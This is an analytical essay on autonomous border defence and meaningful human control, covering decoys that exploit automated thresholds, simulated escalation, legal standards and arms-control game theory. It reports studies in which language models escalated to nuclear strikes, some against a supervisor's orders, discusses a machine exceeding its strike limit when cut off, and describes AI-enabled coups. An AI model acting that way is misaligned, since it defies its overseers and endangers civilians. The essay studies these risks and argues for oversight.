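Suppose the enemy floats a balloon over the river at a different point every night and notes which guns fire, how soon and at what height. After a month it knows the defence's thresholds fairly well. It can then send 300 cheap decoys against a sector with 200 interceptors, and follow with the real attack once the launchers are empty. If the planning software moves the reserve north whenever it counts forty vehicles near the northern ford, the enemy only has to park forty old trucks there to draw the reserve away.

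An enemy could use the same knowledge to make the guns fire on the wrong people. Kallenborn notes that researchers have fooled self-driving cars with stickers on a stop sign, and that at the extreme an enemy might manipulate autonomous weapons into firing on their own side. Kallenborn thinks such tricks may favour the defender on balance, because defenders have more control over the battlefield. That advantage applies on the near bank, but much less in a zone that starts on the enemy's side.

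People fall for feints too. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal in 1973. Israel mobilised reserves that spring, at some expense, but no attack came, and in October it mobilised too late. A machine with fixed thresholds would at least have responded the same way each time, but Israel would have had to pay for every false alarm. If the designers let the machine learn from false alarms, the enemy could train it to ignore the real attack.

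An army can make its machines less predictable by changing the thresholds every week or adding randomness, but the general who signs the authorisation then has a poorer idea of what it permits.

### One incident, twice

The worst fears concern two automated borders facing each other. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a border machine that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. The table shows two versions of such an incident on the river. In both, a boat leaves the far bank at two in the morning with six people aboard, and the far side fires a warning burst over it. A few rounds land near a post on the near bank.

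| Time | People decide on both banks | Machines decide on both banks |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | A foot patrol fires the burst. | A robotic patrol vehicle fires the burst. |
| 02:00:05 | A corporal on the near bank takes cover. The rules of engagement allow return fire. | Microphones trace the shots, and a gun on the near bank destroys the vehicle, as its authorisation allows. |
| 02:00:20 | The corporal looks through a thermal sight, sees the boat, and realises that the patrol is aiming above it. | The far side's network registers an attack from across the river and sends six drones, already flying 3 km away, at the gun. |
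| 02:01:35 | The corporal holds fire and reports. | The drones, flying at 40 metres per second, destroy the gun. Six aircraft over the river count as a raid, so the near side's network sends drones at their control trucks, 8 km beyond the border. |
| 02:04:20 | A lieutenant tells the neighbouring posts to hold fire too. | The second group, flying at 50 metres per second, hits the trucks and kills four soldiers. The far side's network opens rocket fire on the launch sites. |
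| 02:10 | Battalion headquarters phones the duty officer across the river. | The near side's duty officer finishes checking the first alert and reaches the general. |
| 02:15 | The boat lands, and soldiers detain the passengers. | The two heads of government are still waiting to speak. |

In the second version, no machine malfunctions, and each stays within limits that a sensible officer might approve. When the two leaders do speak, one will have an accurate record of bullets landing on their country's soil, and the other will have an accurate record of an attack on a vehicle that had fired only a warning. Neither side could have tested its rules against the other's, because armies keep such rules secret.

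The first version makes people look somewhat better than they are. A frightened corporal might well have shot back and killed somebody. But another person would then have had to decide whether to take the next step, probably some minutes later, and could have chosen to wait.

The second version is also fairly easy to fix. If the far side's network had had to wait for an officer to approve the drones, the incident might have ended at five seconds past two with one broken vehicle. If the army on the near bank had taken Arkin's advice, its gun would have ignored a few stray rounds. Breaking Defense reports that experts in a wargame run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution favoured safety rules for uncrewed craft even if China refused to adopt them, though agreements between rivals would do more. An army's main objection to a pause is that an invasion might begin with this kind of exchange, and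 the enemy would use the pause to cross.

### The flash crash and a wargame about speed

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the argument that AI could cause "flash wars". The name comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell steeply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. A fund manager had decided to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, bets on the main American share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the manager's program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

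This instruction had the same fault as "no crossings". High volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon high-speed trading programs were raising the volume by passing the contracts among themselves. The selling program therefore sold faster into a market with few real buyers. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trades in the contract for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. IFM, a finance-education institute, notes that the pause came exactly at the day's low.

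The crash may also have involved a feint. American prosecutors later said that a trader in London had contributed to it by placing fake orders to make other traders' programs react. Economists disagree about how much those orders mattered.

The Flash Crash shows that programs can produce a result none of their owners wanted, and that a pause as short as five seconds can help. But one exchange could stop everybody at once, and officials cancelled thousands of the strangest trades afterwards. Nobody could stop two hostile armies that way or undo their attacks. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that advisers to the regulators warned five seconds might be too short if there were big news, and there nearly always is after a border clash because somebody has actually fired.

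People had 13 minutes to switch off the selling program before the market's low, and the program kept selling for another six minutes after it. So the crash was not simply too fast for humans, and confusion was probably at least as important as speed. Drones are much slower than trades, so officers have some time to intervene, but only if they can work out what is happening.

RAND, an American research organisation, used a wargame with human players to study machine speed for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the game, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance it, and every side had autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, who led the study, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. Instead the fighting went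 on until people died, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature". The machines' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended and could not manage.

Some of RAND's other findings weaken the case for small states. Crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because an ally that puts its soldiers in danger is visibly committed. Machines are also likely to be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. But RAND also found that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might not look like a weaker commitment. Players changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve, so switching to automatic control on a real border might itself be a threat. These findings all come from one exploratory game, in which the machines presumably behaved as the designers expected machines to behave.

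### Language models as national leaders

More recent experiments replace the human players with language models. These experiments are relevant because planning software such as Maven and Thunderforge already includes language models, although nobody has announced a plan to let one run a war.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) started this line of work with an experiment in which models acted for invented nations. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Those models are long obsolete, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study of twelve later models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Better reasoning did not prevent this. More hopefully,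 *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple changes a user could make greatly reduced escalation in a game like Rivera's.

Payne ran the most detailed of these simulations. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

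In 95% of the games, at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only once by choice. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down 25% of the time. The models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none of them did.

Deadlines made a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other models, largely because they exploited its restraint. In games with a deadline, it won 75% of the time and used nuclear weapons in every game. In one of these, GPT-5.2 behaved cautiously for most of 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would stay below the nuclear threshold. On the next turn, GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign. An authorisation to defend a border "until spring" also contains a deadline, and it might be wise to withhold that date from the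 system.

The simulation also created accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more violent one and telling only that model about the change. These accidents happened in 86% of the games and caused two of the three all-out wars.

Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial. The briefings described one leader as risk-tolerant and told some players that their chance might not come again. The deadlines were part of particular stories, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the other story details.

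Newer work suggests that the set-up of a test affects a model's choices at least as much as which model is tested. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2, on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every condition, but Touchent had presented the decision as a board game in which launching guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate.

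Decisions also varied widely when a question was repeated or the language changed. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model each crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time on only 43% of prompts. On 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others. Touchent found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched an unnecessary strike in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%, while telling it to do so in Japanese lowered it to 37%.

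Some experiments suggest ways to keep the peace. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), pairs of models chose repeatedly between attacking and doing nothing. War broke out in 65% of games. The rate fell to 42.5% when the models could message each other and rose to 100% when they knew there would be exactly ten rounds. The rules made a successful surprise attack the best possible outcome, so a fairly high rate of war is to be expected.

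*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) found milder behaviour in six models given the same crisis exercises as groups of students. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and stability. They picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Both models and students chose harsher actions as the exercise went on. An earlier paper, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared models with 107 national security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive.

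These experiments had chat models choose from a menu of actions. A real border system would have sensors, fixed limits, its own instructions and probably other software able to block a shot, so the experiments can't be used to estimate the probability of war. They do show why an army can't reassure people just by saying its model behaved with restraint in a test. It also has to explain why the model would do so under a different deadline or in another language. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system as an army would use it. An army could run its own border software through thousands of simulated winters, but it can't test it against the software on the other side of the border.

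### A campaign that nobody planned

Suppose the machines hold the river for a winter and kill 90 civilians in 60 strikes, each within the approved limits. Most of the strikes are near one village, because the software detected that strikes there reduced crossings. No order mentions the village. If a human staff had focused the strikes there, one person would have drafted the plan and another would have signed it, and a court could question both about their reasons.

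The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004. Prosecutors of a war crime usually have to show what an individual intended or knew. Commanders can also be held responsible for crimes by their subordinates that they should have prevented. But a machine cannot commit a crime, so there may be no crime that the commander should have prevented.

States remain responsible for what their armed forces do, whether a person or a machine fired. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. The money is worth something to the families, but a payment from the treasury eight years later probably does not make any officer more careful.

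A better answer is to decide in advance that whoever signs the standing authorisation answers for everything done under it. The machines' logs would help. Arkin thought such records could make abuses easier to prove than they are with soldiers, who tend to protect each other. Küsters and Conradie blame the accountability gap more on institutions than on technology. In their view, governments treat accountability as an operational burden, which makes the gap mostly a choice by those governments.

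Punishing a general for a pattern that the general could not have foreseen may be useful even if it seems unfair. A general who expected to answer for it would probably insist on a smaller area, a shorter period and a weekly report on who had died, and those measures would have exposed the pattern by December.

### Force without coffins

Governments may use force more readily when none of their own soldiers are at risk. Kallenborn argues generally that if war is easier to start, it will in theory start more often. On the river, a minister who would never send a platoon across to destroy a launch site might approve a drone strike on it, and then another. The risk would fall on people on the far bank, who don't vote in the minister's elections.

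Low risk to soldiers has also weakened legal checks on war. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that American operations in Libya were not the kind of "hostilities" that need its approval to continue past 60 days, partly because there were no American ground troops and little danger of American casualties. A government that fought with machines could make the same argument in many more wars.

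The counterargument is that losing a machine instead of a soldier also makes it easier not to fight, as when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone in 2019. There is also something ugly about keeping soldiers in danger to make politicians careful. Using machines probably makes it easier both to use force and to hold back. A border held by machines might see more small uses of force, with fewer escalating because a soldier died, though a strike that hit a truck with people in it could still cause escalation.

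### Guards who refuse

On 9 November 1989 an East German official mistakenly announced that citizens could travel to the West immediately. A crowd gathered at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing in Berlin. Harald Jäger, the officer in charge that night, repeatedly phoned his superiors but got no useful orders. Late in the evening he opened the gate.

Soldiers' willingness to refuse orders is not a dependable check. Guards at the same wall had shot dead roughly 90 to 100 people over the years. In Beijing, also in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters, so the authorities imprisoned him and found other officers to lead them. Still, a ruler who needs thousands of people to obey has to consider how many of them won't. Along its border fence with West Germany, East Germany had also installed tens of thousands of devices that fired metal fragments at anyone who touched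 a wire. These devices, which it had removed by the end of 1984, fired automatically, so a crowd could not have got through by persuasion, as it could with guards.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group seize or keep power without depending on other people, by using machines that obey only the group's members. An autonomous border force would give such a group a useful start, because it already has equipment for watching a strip of land and stopping people on foot. Its drones could be redirected toward the capital, whereas guns fixed along a river border would be much less of a threat there.

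Machines would leave far fewer people in a position to refuse orders, but some would remain, because machines need fuel, ammunition and technicians. Engineers could also design the machines to reject orders to act against the country's own citizens, provided that no single person could change the design. The discretion that lets soldiers refuse orders also lets them join coups, most of which depend on soldiers who decide to follow a general instead of the government. Machines that kept operating within the constitution could not take part in one.

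Wars abroad also depend on soldiers agreeing to fight, or at least showing up. When Russia called up 300,000 reservists in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of people left the country. A government with enough machines would not have needed the call-up and would have had less reason to care what those people thought of the war. But Ukraine, which has far fewer people and has struggled to find enough soldiers, might have gained even more from the same machines.

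## What rule would keep the decision with people?

A rule that keeps people in charge of defending a border has to state what they must decide and how often. Suppose that on 1 November a commander activates a zone of guns, drones and sensors on the country's own soil. The zone is 500 kilometres long and 10 kilometres deep, about twice the area of Luxembourg. For 30 days the machines may attack any military vehicle or armed drone that enters. They choose the targets and weapons and move the launchers, and an officer at headquarters can switch everything off.

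The commander has made one decision, and whether that satisfies a rule depends on the unit the rule applies to. If a person must control each attack, and the whole month counts as a single attack, the commander has met the requirement for the month by the first morning.

### How big is an attack?

The phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks" comes from the British campaign group Article 36. The group's paper for diplomats (Article 36, 2016) starts from the premises that it is unacceptable for a machine to use force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, is not in control.

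Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also places the duties of precaution and proportionality on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The military advantage they weigh against civilian harm must be "concrete and direct". An object is a lawful target only if destroying it offers an advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Article 36 argues that only people can carry out these duties, because the law addresses people. However well a program recognises a tank's heat pattern, it is not applying the law. A person therefore has to judge each attack on a specific target at the time, and a machine may not go on to the next attack without a new human judgement.

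Heather Roff, an academic, and Richard Moyes, who helps run Article 36, wrote *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* for the same 2016 talks. Their briefing places the duty at the tactical level, the lowest at which somebody has to make a legal judgement. An army cannot meet it by pointing to orders from a general who plans the campaign. On this view, the commander of the 500-kilometre zone is too senior for their order to count as control, however good the order is.

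This is an interpretation of the law, and not all states have accepted it. McFarland notes in *Minimum levels of human intervention* that the laws of war hardly mention any particular means of controlling a weapon, so lawyers have to infer limits on autonomy from general principles.

Whether a strike is lawful can depend on how many strikes count as one attack. Suppose the machines carry out 60 strikes during the month. Fifty-nine destroy military vehicles and harm no civilians. The other destroys an army fuel truck and kills eleven people in the farmhouse beside it. Judged separately, that strike is probably unlawful, because eleven deaths are a lot for one fuel truck. But if the whole month counts as one attack, the eleven deaths are weighed against sixty vehicles and a successful border defence, and a lawyer might call them proportionate. The advocacy group Article 36 fears that autonomy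 will broaden the meaning of "attack" in this way, and that national weapons reviews won't prevent it, because the broader meaning will also weaken the tests that reviewers apply.

Existing law loosely limits how much can count as one attack. Additional Protocol I forbids an attacker to bombard a town as if several clearly separate military targets in it were one. But it defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary and sets no maximum size. Several states, including Britain, declared when they joined the Protocol that they assess the military advantage of an attack "as a whole", not from its isolated parts. Roff and Moyes accept that one attack may include many uses of force, and that nobody has settled how far apart the targets can be or how long the attack can last.

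One objection to the whole approach is that an army that uses an autonomous weapon does not hand a decision to a machine. *Autonomous control is human control*, an essay on the ICRC's blog, argues that a person specified the decision process earlier and software carries it out. This is true, and it usefully corrects loose talk about machines "deciding" to kill. But a person who decides in advance knows less than one who decides at the time. Article 36 (2024) quotes the ICRC's description of a user who "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)". By the 29th day of the border order, a village in the zone may have emptied or filled with refugees, and the commander's aims may have changed.

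According to Article 36's 2016 paper, when environments are equally complex, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for longer is less predictable, so its user has less control. The environment also matters, because a commander may understand a large area of open sea better than a small area of land.

*Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* objects that nobody knows what "meaningful human control" means in practice. That objection is fair for the word "meaningful". The words "over individual attacks" are more definite, but Roff and Moyes point out that others who adopted the phrase have used it differently.

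### Approving every shot

The strictest rule would require a person to approve every engagement. It would forbid the order to defend a border and Phalanx's automatic mode, so it would need an exception for defences against incoming missiles. It would also do little good if the person approved every engagement without checking it.

One suggested remedy is a minimum decision time, such as five seconds per target. This would at least stop someone from clicking through a list as fast as the screen can refresh. But five seconds is a very low minimum, since five operators could still get through 3,000 targets in under an hour. The intelligence officer who recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name in Gaza took four times as long as this rule would require.

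A limit on how many targets one officer may approve in an hour would probably work better. If the limit were 20, an officer could spend three minutes on each target, and an army that wanted to strike more targets would have to add officers. The limit still wouldn't give those officers a second source of information, which was the main thing missing before the strike on the school at Minab.

### Limits on place, time and target

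The ICRC would allow some autonomous weapons within limits. Since 2021 it has recommended restricting the area, duration and scale of each use, partly so that a person can judge a specific attack. It also wants to confine the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks.

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC asks for a ban on any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact". The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk killing civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also worries that police and armed groups would acquire these weapons.

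A ban of this kind would leave a large gap in a border defended by machines. The guns could stop armoured vehicles by themselves, but infantry could leave their trucks on the far bank and wade across. Soldiers would have to stop them in person, or aim and fire the guns remotely. This gap may be acceptable, because it keeps a person involved in the cases where a deserter or a refugee looks most like an attacker.

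The text that the UN expert group adopted in September 2026 takes a similar approach but is less strict. Its definition covers weapons and components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that earlier drafts had a narrower requirement, that the parts be "functionally integrated". In a network, different radars may find the targets for successive shots, so it may be impossible to specify in advance which equipment makes up the weapon. The 500-kilometre zone could therefore count as one weapon system or several hundred. If it is several hundred, each gun might comply with its own limits while no limit applies to the zone as a whole.

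The draft that states discussed in the final week contained two provisions that bear directly on the border order. One would prohibit use where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. The other would require human judgement and control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, lists the components of this second requirement, including a responsible chain of command, the ability to switch the system off, assurance that only a human can change its targets or mission, and restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and the number of engagements.

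The list is sensible, and the requirement about changing the mission would rule out planning software that widens its own task. But the list names things to restrict without setting the limits. A commander who writes "500 kilometres, 30 days, military vehicles, no more than 400 engagements" has restricted space, time, type and number, as the list requires.

The expert group's chair later said the adopted text still requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them, according to a transcript from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were missing.

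States also disagree about when a person must exercise control. In 2025 the chair asked them whether a person could do so before the system selects a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. If so, and if there is no limit on how long before, a commander's signature on 1 November may count as control over a strike on 30 November. Turkey said in its closing statement, according to a United Nations transcript, that the references to control set no new legal standard. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. The text is not binding, and the review conference in November did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

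### American policy and the Senate's draft

The standard in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has lacked a clear definition, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes. American diplomats told the UN talks in 2018 that it refers to human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. The commander of the border zone has made all four decisions.

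The directive's limits on time and area don't help much either, because they depend on the commander's intentions. If the commander intends the machines to fight along 500 kilometres for 30 days, a system that does that is within the limits.

The reviews are a stronger check. Senior Pentagon officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this for an urgent military need. But the officials review a type of weapon, not each use of it. For example, they might approve a gun for guarding an airfield overnight, and a commander might later connect 400 of these guns along a border for a month. Somebody could argue that the network is a new weapon that needs its own review, but the commander would have a strong incentive to disagree.

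This review process was still in place in the summer of 2026, but it rests on department policy, so Hegseth's new board could waive it. There is also pressure to revise the definitions. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating them because the push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what counts as autonomous.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June 2026, would write the reviews into law, so the board presumably could not change them. The draft would also require that human operators can supervise a system, intervene, stop it and fall back on manual control. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central file of failures and near misses. The draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate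 a nuclear weapon.

Investigators could use those records to explain a cluster of strikes near one village. The draft also requires tests against an enemy who adapts, which would address the decoys and feints that fixed rules encourage. But the Pentagon testing office that would oversee these tests would lose two thirds of its funds under the department's budget request.

The committee did not try to prevent orders like the 30-day one, and it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. An officer who watches the whole zone on a screen and has a working stop button would satisfy most of what the committee asks for. The text is a committee recommendation and binds nobody unless both chambers pass it and the president signs the bill.

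### What a supplier can refuse

One of the firmest American limits on fully autonomous weapons was a private contract term that Anthropic refused to drop. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to run them.

The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed any lawful use. It labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. In March a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures while Anthropic's lawsuit continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law. Neither ruling finally decided whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully.

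The Pentagon reasonably argues that a company should not set the rules for a country's armed forces. Voters cannot remove Amodei, and a later chief executive could change the terms. Competitors may also accept weaker terms. The published part of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon bars the company's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. The directive calls for human judgement but does not require human control over every weapon, so this restriction may exclude very little.

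Anthropic's restriction also covers only weapons, not objectives such as defending a border. Claude could help write the whole border plan, including where the launchers go and when the reserve moves, while another company's software chose the targets. A strict limit on one product would then leave militaries as free as before to delegate the larger decisions.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would drop control as the standard. They start from mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues would let machines be the subordinates. They argue that constant control needs a link that the enemy can jam, and that it gives up the speed that armies want from autonomy.

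In one example, a soldier is badly wounded and helicopters cannot get through, so the commander puts the soldier on a robotic vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks the partly covered one, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only way round adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour. The commander approves this afterwards, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

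The machine in this story was right to exceed its limit, but a border defence that worked the same way would be much more worrying. Suppose a launcher has permission for ten strikes and needs human approval for an eleventh. It has used all ten, jamming has cut its link, and more vehicles are coming. If it may interpret the general's purpose, it can conclude that keeping the enemy out matters more than the limit, and strike again when nobody can enforce that limit.

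Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. In their table of mission-command principles, they mark mutual trust as inapplicable to machines and rate shared understanding, the commander's intent and disciplined initiative as mixed. Human commanders rely on these qualities when they leave so much to a captain. Hepworth and colleagues would also allow a machine to divide its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines, which would make it harder for the commander to know who or what chose a target.

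Still, their proposal covers a whole mission, which most of the others do not. A commander who has to set out the purpose, the limits and the events that require a report will probably think more carefully than one who only approves shots. The proposal would be safer if the machine could not exceed those limits when it lost contact.

### The thirty-day order

The table applies each rule to the order to defend the border. The last column shows how an army could comply without changing much.

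| Rule | Effect on the order | Compliance on paper |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every engagement | Forbids it | An officer approves the software's list in batches |
| Five seconds per decision | Forbids it only if a person must also approve each target | The screen disables the button for five seconds |
| A person controls every individual attack | Forbids it if "attack" keeps its narrow meaning | Lawyers call the month one attack |
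| The ICRC's limits | Probably forbid it at this size, and certainly if the guns may target people | Ten commanders sign orders for 50 kilometres each on the same morning |
| The UN experts' approach | Unclear, since it depends on whether anyone can anticipate the effects | The order lists generous limits on area, time and number |
| Directive 3000.09 | Probably allows it, after any review that the weapons need | The commander records an intention to cover 500 kilometres for 30 days |
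| The Senate committee's draft | Allows it with supervision, records and a way to stop | One officer watches 500 kilometres on a screen |
| Anthropic's terms | Forbid it if Claude selects and engages the targets | Claude writes the plan and other software fires |
| Meaningful human command | Allows it | The general adds a paragraph of intent |

Only the rules based on counting engagements or attacks clearly forbid the order, and one of those depends on how a word is defined. Most of the other rules are weak because they let the commander who wants a large zone set its limits.

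States could set numerical limits, such as a maximum of 50 kilometres and 72 hours. A single set of limits for deserts, cities and sea lanes would be too strict in some places and too loose in others, but negotiators could set different limits for different kinds of terrain. Arms-control treaties contain many numbers that are somewhat arbitrary, but everybody can tell when a state has exceeded one.

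### A rule for the whole objective

Even a perfect rule about attacks would not stop software from running the campaign. A second rule would have to cover the standing authorisation itself. It might provide that:

- an authorisation expires after 72 hours and covers at most 50 kilometres;
- neighbouring authorisations count as one unless a different officer has examined each sector;
- a named officer must renew it, after seeing what the machines attacked under the last one;
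- only the government may approve a strike beyond the border, and each approval covers a stated target and lapses within a day;
- software may propose moving the reserve or extending the zone, but may not order either.

The 30-day order would fail under this rule, but the army could still hold the border with machines. It would need a separate authorisation for each of ten sectors every three days, which makes 100 in the month, or ten for each of ten officers. If there were 60 strikes that month, each officer would have about six to examine over ten renewals. In a full invasion with 6,000 strikes, an officer would have 60 to examine at each renewal, and could give each one a minute if the review lasted an hour. That is not much time, but the strikes have already happened by then, and the officer is mainly looking for a pattern, such as one village that keeps appearing on the list.

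Renewals can become routine. An American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. Renewing a border authorisation could become just as routine. Requiring the officer to write down what had changed since the last renewal would help, as would having somebody from outside the sector take over every few weeks. Neither measure would guarantee careful thought after many renewals.

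Requiring approval for strikes beyond the border is probably the most valuable part of the rule, because such a strike can start or widen a war and there is usually some time to consult first. This requirement would probably have stopped the two-bank incident before anybody died. It would also mean that if the machines' zone began on the Russian side of the border, as Murray suggested it might, the government, rather than a general alone, would have to approve activating them.

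Armies will object that their troops may be under rocket fire before ministers can decide. Once a government has confirmed that an invasion is under way, it could reasonably let commanders return fire at a launcher that is still firing, with that permission lasting a few hours. Strikes on roads, bridges and headquarters further back can usually wait for a minister's approval.

Requiring an officer to renew the machines' authorisation every three days doesn't replace a rule about attacks, because the officer still can't tell what is at a particular ford on a given night. Border defence needs one rule for the people who judge targets and another for the people who judge whether the machines should still be fighting.

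If the defence shut down whenever nobody renewed its authority, an enemy could time an attack for the expiry or kill the officer who was due to sign. It would be better for the machines to fall back to a narrower task, such as shooting down incoming drones and missiles over their own territory. The rule would also need named deputies, and the army would have to accept a weaker defence until it reached one of them.

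## Why would rivals agree, and how far have talks got?

An army that needs a minister's approval to strike across a border will sometimes be slower than one that doesn't. A government might accept that delay if its neighbour required approval too, but probably not otherwise. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) compares attempts to limit weapons from ancient times onwards. It finds that legally binding limits are little or no more likely to survive a war than informal ones. Armies mostly hold back because they fear the enemy will respond in kind.

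### Two games on the river

Suppose each side of the river must choose whether to keep people in charge of the larger decisions about the border or hand those decisions over to machines. The table shows how the near side fares in each case, using invented numbers where higher is better. The far side faces the same choices.

| | Far side keeps human decision | Far side delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Near side keeps human decision | 3 | 0 |
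| Near side delegates | 2 or 4 | 1 |

If both sides keep humans in charge of decisions, the border is fairly quiet and each side scores 3. If both delegate to autonomous systems, neither gains an edge and a stray burst of fire can turn into a battle, so each scores 1. If only one side keeps humans in charge, it scores 0, because it is slower than its neighbour and still exposed to the neighbour's mistakes. The result depends on what the side that delegates scores in that case.

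Suppose each side of a border gets 3 if both keep human decision and 1 if both delegate to autonomous systems. If only one delegates, it gets 2, because speed is useful but worth less than a quiet border, and the other gets 0. Each side then does better by 1 if it matches the other's choice, so keeping human decision is the better choice whenever the chance that the other side keeps it exceeds one half. At 60%, keeping it is worth 1.8 on average and delegating 1.6. At 40%, the averages are 1.2 and 1.4. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Neither side wants to delegate if it expects the other to keep human decision, but either may delegate for fear that the other will.

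Now suppose that a side that delegates alone gets 4, because it might win a war. Delegating is then better by 1 whatever the other side does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so even a side that fully trusted the other would gain by delegating. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but a penalty for cheating can change the result. Delegating brings a certain gain of 1, and the expected loss is the chance of being caught times the loss that follows. Keeping human decision is therefore better only when the expected loss exceeds 1. If the chance of being caught is 25%, the penalty has to exceed 4. If the only penalty is that the other side starts delegating too, the cheater loses 2 a year (3 minus 1), so the breakdown would have to last more than two years to deter cheating.

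People who work on military AI disagree about whether rival states face a prisoner's dilemma. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters in February 2026 that they did, because governments wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while adversaries moved ahead. Hegseth implied the same in his AI memo, where he treated moving too slowly as the greater risk. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, two German arms-control researchers, argued in the journal *Survival* in 2017 that rivals would soon copy any advantage from autonomous weapons, while the danger of accidental escalation would remain. If they are right, the long-run payoff for delegating alone is less than 4. The experts in the CNAS and Hoover wargame went further and favoured some safety rules even if China refused to adopt them.

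Whether rivals would agree to a limit probably depends on which decision a government hands over to machines. Shooting down incoming drones automatically helps the defender whatever the neighbour does and hardly threatens the neighbour, so a rule against it would have little chance. But a government usually has time to consider a strike across the border and gains little by letting a machine decide. For that decision, two governments that both want to keep what they have are probably in an assurance game, in which each prefers to keep humans in charge as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

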